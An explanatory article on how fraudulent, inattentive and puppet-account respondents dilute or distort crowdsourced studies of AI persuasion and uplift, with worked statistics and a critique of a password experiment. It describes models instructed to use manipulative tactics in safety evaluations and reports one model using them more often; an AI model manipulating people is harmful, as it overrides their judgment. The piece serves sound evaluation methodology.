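# Fraudulent and professional respondents in crowdsourced studies of AI, and whether null results can be trusted

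## Who takes part in crowdsourced studies of AI, and what do the studies measure?

In crowdsourced experiments on AI, researchers recruit people through an online platform, pay them a small sum, and have them talk to an AI model, read its output or use it for a task. Researchers have tested whether chatbots change political views, whether they can steer decisions about money or health, and whether novices with a model do better work than novices without one. The method is cheap and quick, and it reaches thousands of people who would never visit a university laboratory.

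Crowdsourced studies are vulnerable because the researcher never meets the participants. Some hurry through without reading, some run several accounts, and some now let a language model answer for them. A study with enough such people can miss a real effect, and its results are then hard to distinguish from those of a study in which the AI had no effect. Safety decisions now depend on telling the two apart.

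### How the platforms find and pay people

A crowdsourcing platform connects researchers with participants. The researcher posts a study with a short description, an expected duration, a payment and some entry conditions, such as being an adult in the UK. Members find the study on a dashboard and click through to a survey or chat page to complete it. The researcher approves the work, and the platform pays the member and keeps a commission. Because members are paid per completed study, they can earn more by finishing faster, and more still by completing the same study twice under two names.

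Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), launched in 2005, is an open marketplace for small online jobs of every kind, and psychologists began using it to recruit participants. Researchers can filter workers by country, number of past jobs and how many of those jobs clients approved, but they must do most other checks themselves. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the psychologist Justin Sulik likens using unfiltered MTurk data to drinking from a river just below a sewer outflow. Many researchers have since moved elsewhere.

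Most of them used first-party panels, of which Prolific and CloudResearch Connect are the best known. On these panels, the company that sells access also recruits the members, checks their identities, keeps their profiles and histories, pays them, and can remove them. Prolific keeps a waitlist and admits people from it as demand requires. *How a leading AI research organization ran one of the largest AI behavioral experiments* (Denison, 2026) describes how Prolific drew on the waitlist to recruit more than 76,000 people in Britain for a study of AI persuasion, with 19 models and over 91,000 conversations in nine weeks. Denison writes for Prolific, and the piece is an advertisement that doesn't report how many participants the researchers had to discard.

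Lucid, an aggregator that the Swedish company Cint bought in 2021, is an exchange that resells access to the members of many other companies' panels. Those members may have joined through a survey site, a shopping-rewards scheme or a mobile game, and each supplier sets its own rules for vetting and paying them. Software routes them to surveys they qualify for. The researcher gets a large and varied sample at a low price, but knows little about how any one person came to be in it. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), a literature review by a survey research institute at the University of Chicago, lists the use of multiple vendors and subcontractors among the causes of gaps in fraud prevention.

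Vetting people when they sign up has limits even on a first-party panel, because a member can pass an identity check and then hand the account to someone else. Leib Litman, a psychologist and cofounder of CloudResearch, which competes with some of these platforms, told the Association for Psychological Science about Facebook posts in which people buy and sell MTurk worker IDs.

### A persuasion study, step by step

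A persuasion study measures how much an AI model changes people's attitudes, beliefs or choices. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine such studies, run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants from crowd-working platforms in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered topics in public policy, finance and health.

Each participant first rates a belief on a scale from 0 to 100. Some are then randomly assigned to discuss the topic with a language model for at least five exchanges. The model has hidden instructions to argue for one side and, in one version, to use specific manipulative tactics as well. Others are assigned to turn over a set of static information cards instead. Everyone then rates the belief again and completes two tasks that test whether the new opinion affects behaviour. One task asks for a commitment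 in principle, and the other asks for money. In an earlier study of the same type, the tasks were signing a petition and donating to a cause. The session ends with a debriefing that includes a compulsory quiz.

The information cards are also one-sided, so the study measures how much *more* a conversation persuades than a slanted set of cards does. A finding of no difference would show only that the model was about as persuasive as the cards, not that it failed to persuade. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's public summary of the work, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

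### An uplift study, step by step

An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot helps lay people identify an illness from its symptoms. Every participant gets the same ten written cases. Half the participants can use the chatbot, while the other half have a search engine or nothing. The researchers mark the answers against a key that doctors wrote in advance. If people with the chatbot get 62% right and people without it get 55%, the uplift is seven percentage points.

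The meaning of an uplift result depends on what the comparison group may use. Almost any reference source would show uplift over a group with no help. Safety researchers usually want a comparison with people who can use a search engine, which isolates what the model adds to information people could already find. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) cites a trial of this type by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices attempted physical laboratory work relevant to a biological threat, some with language models and others with internet access only.

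That trial was not crowdsourced. It took place in a laboratory, where somebody can see who is doing the work and what is on their screen. In an online uplift study, the researcher sees only a submitted answer and has to trust that a participant in the group without AI did not open a chatbot in another tab.

### Effects, intervals and null results

In both designs, the group that gets the AI is the treatment arm and the comparison group is the control arm. Because assignment is random, the two groups should differ at the start only by chance. The average treatment effect is the average outcome in the treatment arm minus the average outcome in the control arm.

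Take a persuasion study with 300 people in each arm, and suppose that individual changes in rating scatter with a standard deviation of 20 points. The treatment arm moves six points towards the model's position on average, and the control arm moves four. The estimated effect is two points. But another 600 people would have given a somewhat different figure, so researchers attach a confidence interval, a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. With these numbers the usual 95% interval runs from about −1.2 to 5.2 points. (The "95%" describes the method: over many repeated studies, 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true effect.)

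The interval includes zero, so the study found no statistically significant effect, which is called a null result. The interval also includes five points, which might matter a great deal in a close election. A null result means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a worrying one, depending on the width of the interval. If a real effect exists and the study missed it, the result is a false null.

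How often that happens depends on power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists. The study above would detect a true effect of five points about 86% of the time, but a true effect of three points only about 45% of the time. Because power falls so steeply as the effect shrinks, participants who do not respond to the treatment can weaken a study even when they are a minority. They pull the average effect towards zero, which statisticians call attenuation, and they may also add scatter.

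### Four kinds of problem participant

People often call all bad respondents "bots", which has misled researchers. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Margaret Webb and June Tangney concluded in 2022 that fewer than 3% of the responses in their MTurk sample came from humans, partly because so many had failed attention checks (questions with an obvious or instructed answer). Sulik objected that humans fail such checks at similar rates, especially in a long, dull and badly paid survey. Litman's team invited suspicious respondents to video interviews and found real people, many of them abroad and with weak English. Telling these kinds of participants apart matters more in an experiment than in a survey, because each kind distorts the comparison between the arms differently.

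An inattentive respondent is a genuine participant who answers without reading carefully. In a persuasion study, this person types "ok" five times to get through the compulsory exchanges, then either returns the slider to roughly where it was, which records little or no change, or places it at random, which adds noise. Either way, the respondent hasn't taken in the argument, so the study will probably underestimate the argument's effect, a bias called attenuation.

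Professional respondents are real people who take very many paid studies, which is not fraud. They read well enough, and their answers are their own. But they recognise attention checks, may guess what the researcher hopes to find, and may have argued with a chatbot about the same policy the week before. Respondents who have already heard the arguments have less room to change their views, while those who like to please the researcher may shift their answers further than they otherwise would, so the direction of the error is hard to predict.

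Puppet accounts are several participant accounts run by one person, the puppeteer, but the analysis treats each account as a separate person. Ten such accounts may hold little more information than a single participant, yet the standard formula counts them as ten, so the confidence interval is too narrow. The puppeteer may also have accounts in both arms, see both the chatbot and the cards, and work out what the study is about. If all ten accounts then give much the same answers regardless of what they were shown, they dilute the effect. They can also create a false effect if most of them land in one arm by chance, or if the puppeteer answers to fit the study's apparent purpose.

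The last group uses AI to produce answers. Some participants ask a language model to tidy up a sentence, while others paste in the question and copy out the reply. In the most extreme case, an AI agent respondent, which is software driven by a language model, completes the whole study. NORC also describes fraudsters who answer the opening screening questions by hand and then automate the rest. In an uplift study, a control participant who consults a chatbot has received the treatment, and if enough of them do so, the results of the two arms converge even when the model helps a great deal. In a persuasion study, an agent has no belief to change. Its second rating is a language model's prediction of what a person would say after such a conversation, which could be no movement or a made-up concession.

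Only some of these people are fraudulent respondents, meaning participants who lie about their identity, location or eligibility, take part more than once, or let software answer for them. The term clearly covers puppet accounts and AI agents, but not inattentive or professional respondents. Screening that does not separate these groups will exclude honest participants, and NORC warns that low effort by genuine respondents produces the same warning signs as fraud.

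### Null results in safety decisions

A false null result in AI safety research can help clear a model for release, whereas in most of social science it only prevents a publication. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes countermeasures. The level for harmful manipulation, which the company still labels exploratory, applies to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", where severe harm could reasonably result. If the company's assessment indicates that a model has reached none of the levels, it treats further development and deployment as an acceptable risk.

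The main evidence on manipulation comes from people on a crowdsourcing platform. When Google DeepMind assessed its Gemini 3 Pro model in November 2025, it recruited 610 participants through Prolific. Of these, 421 talked to a model instructed to persuade and 189 read flashcards. The study compared the groups by odds ratio, which is the odds of a change in belief or behaviour in one group divided by the odds in the other, so a value of one means no difference. Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both outperformed the flashcards on most measures. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant, although the newer one used manipulative tactics more often. The results did not come near the "alert threshold", an early warning level set below the critical level, and Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

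Only the comparison between the two models produced a null result. The comparison with the flashcards showed an effect that was judged too small to worry about. A contaminated sample can mislead a safety assessment without erasing an effect, because attenuation would bias both findings in the same reassuring direction. It shrinks the gap between an older and a newer model, and it pulls an odds ratio down towards one, further below any alert threshold.

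Uplift studies also inform these decisions, but they carry less weight. Google DeepMind cited several pieces of evidence that Gemini 3 Pro would not give low- or medium-resource attackers significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One was a set of preliminary results from the Panoplia trial, which had tested an earlier Gemini model. Most of the other evidence came from expert testing and question sets.

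The practice has continued with newer models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, again includes an assessment of harmful manipulation. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reported that the model's influence on people in "human behavioural studies" was below the alert threshold. The card gives no sample size or recruitment method, and refers readers to a longer report. It includes the caveat that test conditions may not bring out everything a model can do. That caveat usually refers to how testers prompt the model, but tests would also miss a model's abilities if participants never read its messages.

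## How can fraudulent respondents hide a real effect?

An experiment averages the responses from every account in each arm, including accounts whose owners never took in the treatment. If a chatbot moves attentive people by five points but a third of the accounts belong to people who clicked straight through, the study will find an effect of a little over three points. That may well be too small to reach statistical significance, in which case the study would report a false null.

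### The mixture formula

The contamination rate, written π, is the share of a sample whose answers do not reflect a genuine response to the treatment. Within the treatment arm, the average outcome is a weighted average over the two groups:

treatment average = (1 − π) × genuine average + π × fraudulent average

The control average breaks down in the same way. Subtracting it from the treatment average, and keeping the genuine and the fraudulent terms apart, gives the mixture formula:

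measured effect = (1 − π) × genuine effect + π × effect among fraudulent respondents

Each "effect" is the difference between the arms within that group. The subtraction works only if π is the same in both arms. Random assignment makes π equal, apart from chance differences, as long as fraud does not depend on the arm an account is assigned to and nobody drops out partway through.

Suppose that fraudulent respondents give the same answers, on average, whichever arm they are in. Their effect is then zero, so the last term vanishes and the measured effect is (1 − π) times the genuine one. This holds even if their answers aren't random or near the middle of the scale. For example, someone who would drag the slider to 90 in either arm has an effect of zero.

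*A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) derives the same result for inattention. The effect in the full sample equals the effect among people who engage with the treatment, multiplied by the share who engage, provided that the treatment's effects on everyone else average to zero. For example, if the measured effect is 3.25 points and 65% of the sample engaged, the effect among the engaged is 5 points. The share who engage is hard to estimate because attention checks pass some inattentive people and fail some attentive ones. Nakamura and Imai need three separate checks, with errors unrelated to one another, to estimate it at all. A puppeteer who reads well enough to pass all three would still count as engaged.

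Medical researchers have met the same problem with patients who never take up the treatment. *The distillation method*, a paper on trials of new ways to deliver health care, describes such a trial as diluted and warns that innovators may discard an intervention that works for some patients. For crowdsourced studies, the natural starting point is to assume that fraudulent respondents show exactly zero effect, though this is probably a bit harsh, since suspicious respondents in survey experiments have sometimes shown a weakened effect rather than none.

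### What dilution does to power

Power depends on the ratio of the effect to its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample to the next. With n people per arm and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error is σ × √(2/n). A fraudulent share of π multiplies the effect by (1 − π) but leaves the standard error roughly unchanged if fraudulent answers vary about as much as genuine ones. Because the standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, restoring the original ratio takes a sample 1/(1 − π)² times as large.

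If a study has 400 people per arm and a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0–100 scale, the standard error of the estimated effect is about 1.77 points. A true effect of 5 points is then 2.83 standard errors from zero. An estimate is significant beyond 1.96 standard errors, so the study's power, or chance of a significant result, is about 81%, just above the usual target of 80%. If 35% of the accounts are fraudulent, the expected effect falls to 3.25 points, or 1.84 standard errors, and power drops to 45%.

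| Contamination rate | Expected effect (points) | Power with everyone kept | Accounts per arm needed to restore 81% | Accounts per arm after perfect removal | Power after perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.00 | 81% | 400 | 400 | 81% |
| 10% | 4.50 | 72% | 494 | 360 | 77% |
| 35% | 3.25 | 45% | 947 | 260 | 63% |
| 55% | 2.25 | 25% | 1,975 | 180 | 48% |

The two highest rates are roughly the shares of puppet accounts that *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?* (Wang, Jui and Thorpe, 2025) estimated for two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). At a rate of 55%, the study would miss a real five-point effect three times out of four.

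Removing the fraudulent accounts helps even though it shrinks the sample. Keeping them multiplies the ratio of effect to standard error by (1 − π), while removing them multiplies it by √(1 − π), which is always larger. But even perfect removal does not restore all the lost power. At a contamination rate (π) of 35%, it leaves 520 of the 800 accounts recruited, and power is 63%. A team that expects this rate needs about 615 accounts per arm if it can reliably identify the fraudulent ones, and 947 if it can't. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, written for medical trials in which patients depart from their assigned treatment, likewise recommends enlarging the sample in advance, because researchers often cannot recover the lost power later without assumptions they cannot check.

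A bigger sample restores power but doesn't correct the size of the estimate. With 400 accounts per arm and 35% fraud, a typical estimate is 3.25 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 6.7. That is a null result, but the interval contains the true value of 5. With 4,000 accounts per arm and 55% fraud, a typical result is highly significant and looks precise, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.3 that excludes the true value.

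Dilution makes it harder for a drug company to prove that its product works, so regulators can tolerate it. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, explains why dilution becomes a concern for regulators when the aim is to show that one treatment is no worse than another. If all the patients stopped taking their drugs soon after enrolling, neither drug could outperform the other, and each would probably qualify as no worse. Safety comparisons between an old and a new AI model resemble this kind of trial, because finding no difference is reassuring.

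### Noisy answers and repeated answers

The table is based on the assumption that fraudulent and genuine answers have the same variance. The variances may differ, and it matters a lot which is larger.

Suppose a study measures the change between a first and a second rating, and this change has a standard deviation of 25 among genuine respondents. Among respondents who place both sliders at random, the standard deviation is about 41. If 35% of the sample does this, the overall standard deviation rises to about 31, and power falls from 45% to roughly 31%. Researchers ask for a first rating because it makes the estimate more precise, and *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* describes recent evidence for that gain as compelling. The gain exists because people's first ratings predict their second ones, and random clicking removes that relationship.

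Other respondents put the slider back where it was before. They add no scatter, so the overall standard deviation falls to about 20 and power is about 62%, nearly what perfect removal would have given, but the expected estimate is still 3.25 points. A sample with many such respondents produces fewer null results than the table suggests, but it understates the effect and gives a misleadingly narrow interval around the estimate.

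### One puppeteer in both arms

The fraudulent respondents discussed so far ignore the treatment. Puppet accounts can completely hide an effect even if the person running them reads every word and sincerely changes their mind.

Suppose a puppeteer completes a study from ten accounts, one after another. Each account has an equal chance of being assigned to the chatbot or the control arm, so about five are controls. The first chat shifts the puppeteer's opinion by five points, and the shift lasts. Every control account completed after that chat also reports the shifted opinion. On average, only about one of the five control accounts comes before the first chat, so across many such puppeteers the measured effect is about one point instead of five. Analysing the change between two ratings from each account gives the same result, because only the first chat changes the puppeteer's opinion. With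 two accounts per puppeteer, the measured effect is 3.75 points.

Nakamura and Imai's derivation does not cover this case. Like most analyses of randomised experiments, it assumes that a respondent's answers depend only on that respondent's own assignment. That assumption fails when a puppeteer answers from a second account using what they learned from the first.

Earlier exposure to a study appears to weaken effects even among ordinary participants. In *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes* (2015), Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues invited people who had completed 12 psychology tasks online to repeat them a few days, a week or a month later. The average effect fell from 0.82 standard deviations to 0.63, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant*, and the fall was largest among people who switched to a different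 condition the second time. Carry-over between arms would produce this pattern, although Chandler and colleagues had no direct evidence of the mechanism. Carry-over could be stronger for a puppeteer, who may have only minutes to forget the first condition rather than days or weeks.

A small amount of repeat participation can be harmless. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested chatbots that argue people out of conspiracy theories. Its first experiment recruited in two waves, and 75 people took part twice. The analysis kept their second submissions, although 58 of them had already talked to the AI. Leaving out the repeat participants changed the comparisons between conditions by at most 0.78 points on a 100-point scale. But they made up only about 6% of the final sample of 1,290, and the researchers could find them because each had used the same account both times. Puppet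 accounts have different IDs, so a search for duplicate IDs won't find them.

A puppeteer may also learn the study's purpose from one account and then resist the chatbot in all the others. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that chatbots persuade people less when those people know that persuasion is the aim. In *Just the Facts*, though, one group learned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and the chatbot reduced their conspiracy beliefs about as much as everyone else's. Perhaps forewarning matters less when the chatbot has strong factual evidence. It is hard to say how much a puppeteer's knowledge shrinks the measured effect, and the amount will vary from study to study.

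Leakage between arms doesn't always shrink the measured effect. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials*, which covers patients who obtain the other group's treatment, distinguishes leakage that is equal in both directions, which reduces the effect, from unequal leakage, which can reduce or exaggerate it. A larger sample doesn't solve the problem in either case. Puppeteers probably cause unequal leakage in most AI studies, because a vivid argument with a chatbot carries over more than a chat about pets.

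### When many accounts answer alike

*The Online Laboratory* (2010), an early paper on experiments in online labour markets, compared the risk of one person holding multiple accounts to the possible but highly unlikely problems of any laboratory, though it acknowledged that the question was ultimately empirical. Fifteen years later, Wang and colleagues reported 57 accounts that apparently belonged to one person.

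One person running 57 accounts will tend to give similar answers in all of them, but the false positive rate stays at about 5% if the software assigns each account to an arm separately. Suppose the treatment affects nobody, and someone with ten accounts answers 90 in all of them. They would have answered 90 from each account in either arm, and each account's arm is chosen by a separate coin toss, just as it would be for ten strangers who all happened to answer 90. Chance will sometimes put eight of the ten accounts in the treatment arm and raise its average, but the usual standard error already allows for that kind of luck.

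This depends on each account being assigned separately. If the software recognised a returning browser and sent all its accounts to the same arm, their identical answers would all fall in that arm. In the running example, if the 140 fraudulent accounts in each arm belonged to 14 puppeteers with ten accounts each, and each puppeteer gave the same answer from all ten, the false positive rate would be about 34%.

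Even with separate assignment, the study's 800 accounts represent only 548 people (520 genuine respondents and 28 puppeteers). The test of whether the treatment affects *anyone* remains sound. But the confidence interval is too narrow for estimating the effect on people in general, because persuasion works better on some people than on others.

### Unequal dropout

Random assignment balances the arms only at the start. Most analyses include only participants who finish, and a long chat gives people more reasons to leave than a page of text does.

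Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, found that dropout in online experiments is common and often differs between conditions. In an example described in Pacific Standard's *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, they asked some participants to justify their views on gun control in writing and gave a control group nothing to write. Nobody left the control group, but 36% of the writing group did, most of them opponents of gun control. The people who remained were therefore more supportive on average, which made it look as if writing had changed people's minds.

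AI studies have smaller versions of the same imbalance. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) assigned people to a debunking chat, a chat on an irrelevant topic or a static list of facts. Thirty-two people dropped out of the debunking chat, three dropped out of the irrelevant chat, and nobody dropped out of the list condition. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, 5.1% of people left the debunking chat before the final rating, compared with 2.4% in an irrelevant chat and under 1% of those who read a single message from the AI. The length of the task may therefore not fully explain why people leave. Some seem to leave because they dislike having their beliefs challenged, and because these people would have been the hardest to persuade, their absence makes the chatbot look more persuasive than it is.

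Fraudulent respondents have different reasons for leaving. A puppeteer who earns a fixed fee per account has little patience for a long conversation. Suppose that 35% of the accounts in each arm are fraudulent at the start, and that half of those in the chat arm give up while those in the control arm all finish. Fraud now makes up 21% of the chat arm and 35% of the control arm, so the two fraudulent averages no longer cancel out. With a true effect of five points, the measured effect becomes

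0.79 × 5 + 0.14 × (genuine control average − fraudulent average)

If the outcome is the final rating and fraudulent respondents average 50, the estimated effect depends on the average rating of genuine respondents in the control arm. If that average is 60, the study finds an effect of 5.3 points, slightly more than the true effect. If it is 40, the study finds 2.6 points.

Using changes between ratings usually removes most of this distortion, because neither group changes much in the control arm. It fails when a study admits only people whose first rating was high, as debunking studies must, since they need participants who believe the conspiracy theory. A person who clicks at random, and whose first answer happens to fall above 50, starts at 75 on average and ends at 50, which looks like a 25-point loss of belief with or without a chatbot. Suppose the chatbot reduces genuine participants'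 belief by ten points and 35% of accounts click at random. If all the random clickers stay, the measured effect is 6.5 points. If half of them abandon the chat, it falls to 4.4 points, because more of these false losses remain in the control arm. *Just the Facts* used checks on attention and writing quality that would catch many such people, so this example illustrates a risk of the design and does not show that the study was affected.

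Researchers commonly correct for uneven dropout in two ways. One is to put everyone who left back into the analysis and assume they had not changed their minds. The other, called Lee bounds, is to discard just enough people from the arm that lost fewer to make the completion rates match. The analyst calculates the effect twice, once after discarding that arm's highest scorers and once after discarding its lowest scorers instead. For people who would have finished in either arm, the true effect lies between the two results, as long as the treatment only ever pushes people in one direction, towards leaving or towards staying. Costello, Rabb and colleagues used both methods in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Dropout differed between conditions in two of four studies, with fewer people leaving the AI and control arms than the arm with human persuaders, and the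 bounds on the AI's advantage stayed above zero. That is decent evidence that dropout did not create the advantage. However, Lee bounds treat the answers of everyone who finished as genuine, so they don't correct for fraudulent respondents who stayed.

Many studies test whether dropout differs between arms and look no further if it doesn't. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment on persuasion by voice, lost about 29% of the participants who had passed its first attention check. The difference in dropout between its four conditions had a p-value of 0.064, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers took this as no evidence of a difference. The logs are more reassuring than the test, since most of the people who left had never started a conversation, which suggests technical trouble. But a non-significant test for dropout is itself a null result and may be false. Even when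 dropout *rates* are equal, different kinds of people can leave each arm, such as honest but busy participants in one and puppeteers in the other.

### When fraud exaggerates an effect

Everything in the power table depends on the treatment having no effect on fraudulent respondents, but it may have one. Someone who wants the payment and worries that the researcher might reject their work has a reason to give whatever answer the researcher seems to want. In the treatment arm, a chatbot that keeps arguing for one side makes that answer fairly obvious.

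If fraudulent respondents move ten points towards the chatbot's position and don't move in the control arm, they can inflate the measured effect. With a true effect of five points and 35% of respondents fraudulent, the measured effect is 0.65 × 5 + 0.35 × 10, or 6.75 points. The study overstates the true effect whenever fraudulent respondents move further towards the chatbot's position than genuine ones do. If they move only two points, they still lower the measured effect, but by less than if they had not moved at all. If they move away from the chatbot's position, they lower it more, and a move of 9.3 points away cancels the genuine effect.

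The most worrying case is a chatbot that persuades nobody, because eager respondents will make it appear persuasive. Respondents who click indifferently won't systematically create an effect. If 35 per cent of respondents are eager and each moves ten points, the measured effect is 3.5 points, which would be statistically significant in about half of studies with 400 accounts per arm. AI agent respondents could also produce a false effect if they guess the hypothesis and answer to fit it.

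The choice of control task affects how much of this eagerness to please ends up in the result. In *Just the Facts*, some control participants chatted with the AI about cats and dogs, which gave them no hint that their belief in a conspiracy theory ought to fall. Eager respondents could therefore pick up that hint only in the treatment arm. In Google DeepMind's manipulation studies, they could pick up a hint from the control arm's one-sided cards as easily as from the chatbot, so much of the false change in their answers would cancel out when the researchers compared the arms.

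## What did the study that found puppet accounts show?

The two highest contamination rates in the power table, 35% and 55%, come from researchers who weren't looking for fraud. Wang and colleagues, who study passwords and PINs, ran two experiments on MTurk in 2022 to test ways of helping people create or remember them. Many of the accounts shared a password or PIN with other accounts. The researchers concluded that puppeteers were running a third of the accounts in one experiment and over half in the other, and that leaving those accounts in made an effective treatment look ineffective. Their conclusion about puppeteers is well supported, at least for the first experiment, but their conclusion about the treatment depends heavily on how they chose which accounts to remove.

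### A password experiment with 558 accounts

The first experiment tested PiXi, a web page meant to nudge people away from their usual passwords. Before registering, the user picks a book, film or image, usually from 20 the software has drawn at random, then picks three keywords from random excerpts of text about it. The keywords appear on a black screen for three seconds and stay beside the registration form while the user makes up a password. Wang, Salehi-Abari and Thorpe (2023), in *PiXi*, compared PiXi with an ordinary registration form and with PiXi-Hints, which also prompts for the keywords at login. They admitted only US workers with an approval rate of at least 95% and paid them 85 cents for about seven minutes.

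Of the 558 accounts, 193 shared an improbable password with at least one other account. These 193 fell into 31 groups, and Wang and colleagues treated each group as the work of one puppeteer. Thirteen groups had only two accounts. The three largest had 57, 19 and 13, nearly half of the 193.

Two strangers can choose the same password, so the researchers calculated how likely that was. They looked up each shared password in Pwned Passwords, a public collection from data breaches, and took its frequency there as the chance, p, that any one person would choose it. The chance that at least k people out of n choose it independently is then a binomial probability:

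P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n

The highest of the 31 results is about 1 in 60,000. The password that 57 accounts used has a p of about four in a billion, so it should hardly ever appear even once in a sample this size.

The calculation assumes that people choose passwords for a seven-minute paid task as they do for their own accounts, which is doubtful. The group of 19 shared a very common password, with a p of about one in 800. If workers were twenty times as likely to use it for a throwaway account, about 14 of the 558 would do so by chance, and 19 would not be very surprising. No such adjustment could explain the group of 57. Those accounts must have had a common source, though it could be several people in one office working from the same notes. The count may therefore include accounts that were not puppets, but it also misses puppets whose puppeteer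 varied the password, so the true number could be higher or lower than 193.

People seem to have run these accounts by hand. Wang and colleagues looked for signs of automation, such as identical scrolling or identical answers to every multiple-choice question. Only one group showed more than one sign. None of its three accounts used the search box and all of them took the first item offered, which a bored person might also do. Few puppeteers returned for the second session a week later, and those who did misremembered their passwords, getting capitals or digits wrong. Most puppeteers could also pass the attention check, which asked whether seven plus three equals eight.

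### The PIN experiment

In the second experiment, the evidence for puppet accounts was that some accounts had identical stored PINs. Wang and colleagues give the chance of a coincidence as 0.00016, which is the chance that one *particular* four-digit PIN turns up at least twice among 181 people, if all 10,000 PINs are equally likely. But any repeated PIN would have raised suspicion, and repeats are common, just as two people in a small crowd often share a birthday. The 181 people form 16,290 pairs, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching, so the chance of at least one match is about 80%.

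A single match is therefore no evidence of fraud, but the researchers flagged nearly 400 accounts, and that many matches are evidence of it. Chance would produce only roughly 12 matching accounts across the whole experiment if accounts were compared within groups of about 181, and about 47 if every account were compared with every other.

It's unclear how many accounts were flagged as puppets. The paper gives both 689 and 698 participants, and both 384 and 394 puppets, while its breakdown of participants adds up to 701. These may be typing errors. A more serious problem is that it describes 38 puppeteers with at most eight accounts each, which makes no more than 304 accounts. Until someone resolves this, the 56% figure is less trustworthy than the one from the first experiment. For that experiment the paper gives 33%, 34.6% and 35.1% in different places, but the 31 group sizes add up to 193,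 which is 34.6% of 558.

Wang and colleagues find it noteworthy that puppet and inattentive accounts together made up 57% of accounts in the first experiment, close to the puppet share in the second. By the counts in the 2023 *PiXi* paper, those two groups made up only 45%. The total reaches 57% only if it includes another 67 accounts that the researchers dropped for weak passwords or inconsistent questionnaire answers.

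### The results with and without puppets

Wang and colleagues analysed the password experiment twice to show how puppet accounts can affect a finding. They compared the three arms on password length, score on the zxcvbn password meter, and resistance to guessing (whether cracking software would need up to a million guesses, up to 10¹⁴, or more).

| Outcome | p-value, cleaned data | p-value, puppets included |
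|---|---|---|
| Password length | 0.002 | 0.024 |
| Resistance to guessing | 0.002 | 0.466 |
| zxcvbn score | 0.022 | 0.321 |

All three results are significant in the cleaned data, but none is significant with the puppets included. The clearest change is in resistance to guessing. With the puppets included, the result for length has a p-value of 0.024, which would have counted as significant in a single test. It falls short only because the researchers ran three tests and so required the smallest p-value to be below 0.0167. (The paper prints 0.024 as if it were below that limit.)

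The cleaned column repeats the results published in 2023, which came from 238 accounts. The researchers had dropped the puppets, the 67 accounts just mentioned, and 58 that failed the attention check. So if the uncleaned column covers everyone, the comparison shows the combined effect of all three exclusions.

The change in effect size is also much smaller than reported. Effect size is measured here by η², the share of the variation in an outcome that differences between the arms account for. For length, the reported η² falls from a "large" 0.44 in the cleaned data to a "small" 0.0202, but recalculating the first figure from the published test statistic gives about 0.05. The zxcvbn figure of 0.32 has a misplaced decimal point, since the 2023 paper gives 0.032.

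Nor do Wang and colleagues state how many accounts the uncleaned column contains. For a comparison of three arms, the p-value follows from η² and the number of accounts N:

p = (1 − η²)^((N − 3)/2)

This calculation reproduces the cleaned result for length. For the uncleaned result, it implies a sample of about 370 accounts, which is hard to explain because the full sample was 558 and the cleaned sample plus the puppets would be 431. With either sample size, an η² of 0.0202 would give a p-value below 0.0167, and the effect on length would have stayed significant with the puppets included.

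### Removing accounts because of their passwords

The filter identified puppet accounts by their repeated passwords, and passwords were also what the experiment measured. Dropping participants based on something measured after the treatment is called post-treatment exclusion. If the treatment affects who gets dropped, the arms may no longer be comparable, just as with uneven dropout.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, give the example of a civics class intended to raise voter turnout. Suppose the analysis covers only students with little interest in politics *after* the class. Those who took the class are the students it couldn't interest, while those who didn't take it include many whom it would have interested. Comparing the two groups could make a useful class appear to lower turnout. The bias can be of any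 size and in either direction, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it. Of 75 experiments published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, 19 had dropped participants in this way.

In the password experiment, the treatment could directly affect which accounts the filter dropped. A puppeteer with several accounts in the PiXi arm sees different keywords each time. If the puppeteer works them into the password, each account gets a different password and the filter finds nothing. The filter removes accounts where the puppeteer ignored the keywords and typed the usual password, so the puppets that remain are the ones that responded to the nudge. A puppeteer using the ordinary form has no reason to vary the password, so the filter catches more puppets there.

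An invented example shows how this can create a false effect. Each arm has 60 honest accounts, with passwords averaging 12 characters, and 40 puppets, with passwords averaging 16. The nudge doesn't lengthen any passwords, but it leads half the puppets in its arm to use different passwords from one another. Before cleaning, both arms average 13.6 characters. Cleaning removes all 40 puppets from the ordinary arm but only 20 from the nudge arm. The averages fall to 12 and 13, so the nudge appears to add a character. If the puppets' passwords had averaged eight characters, it would appear to remove one.

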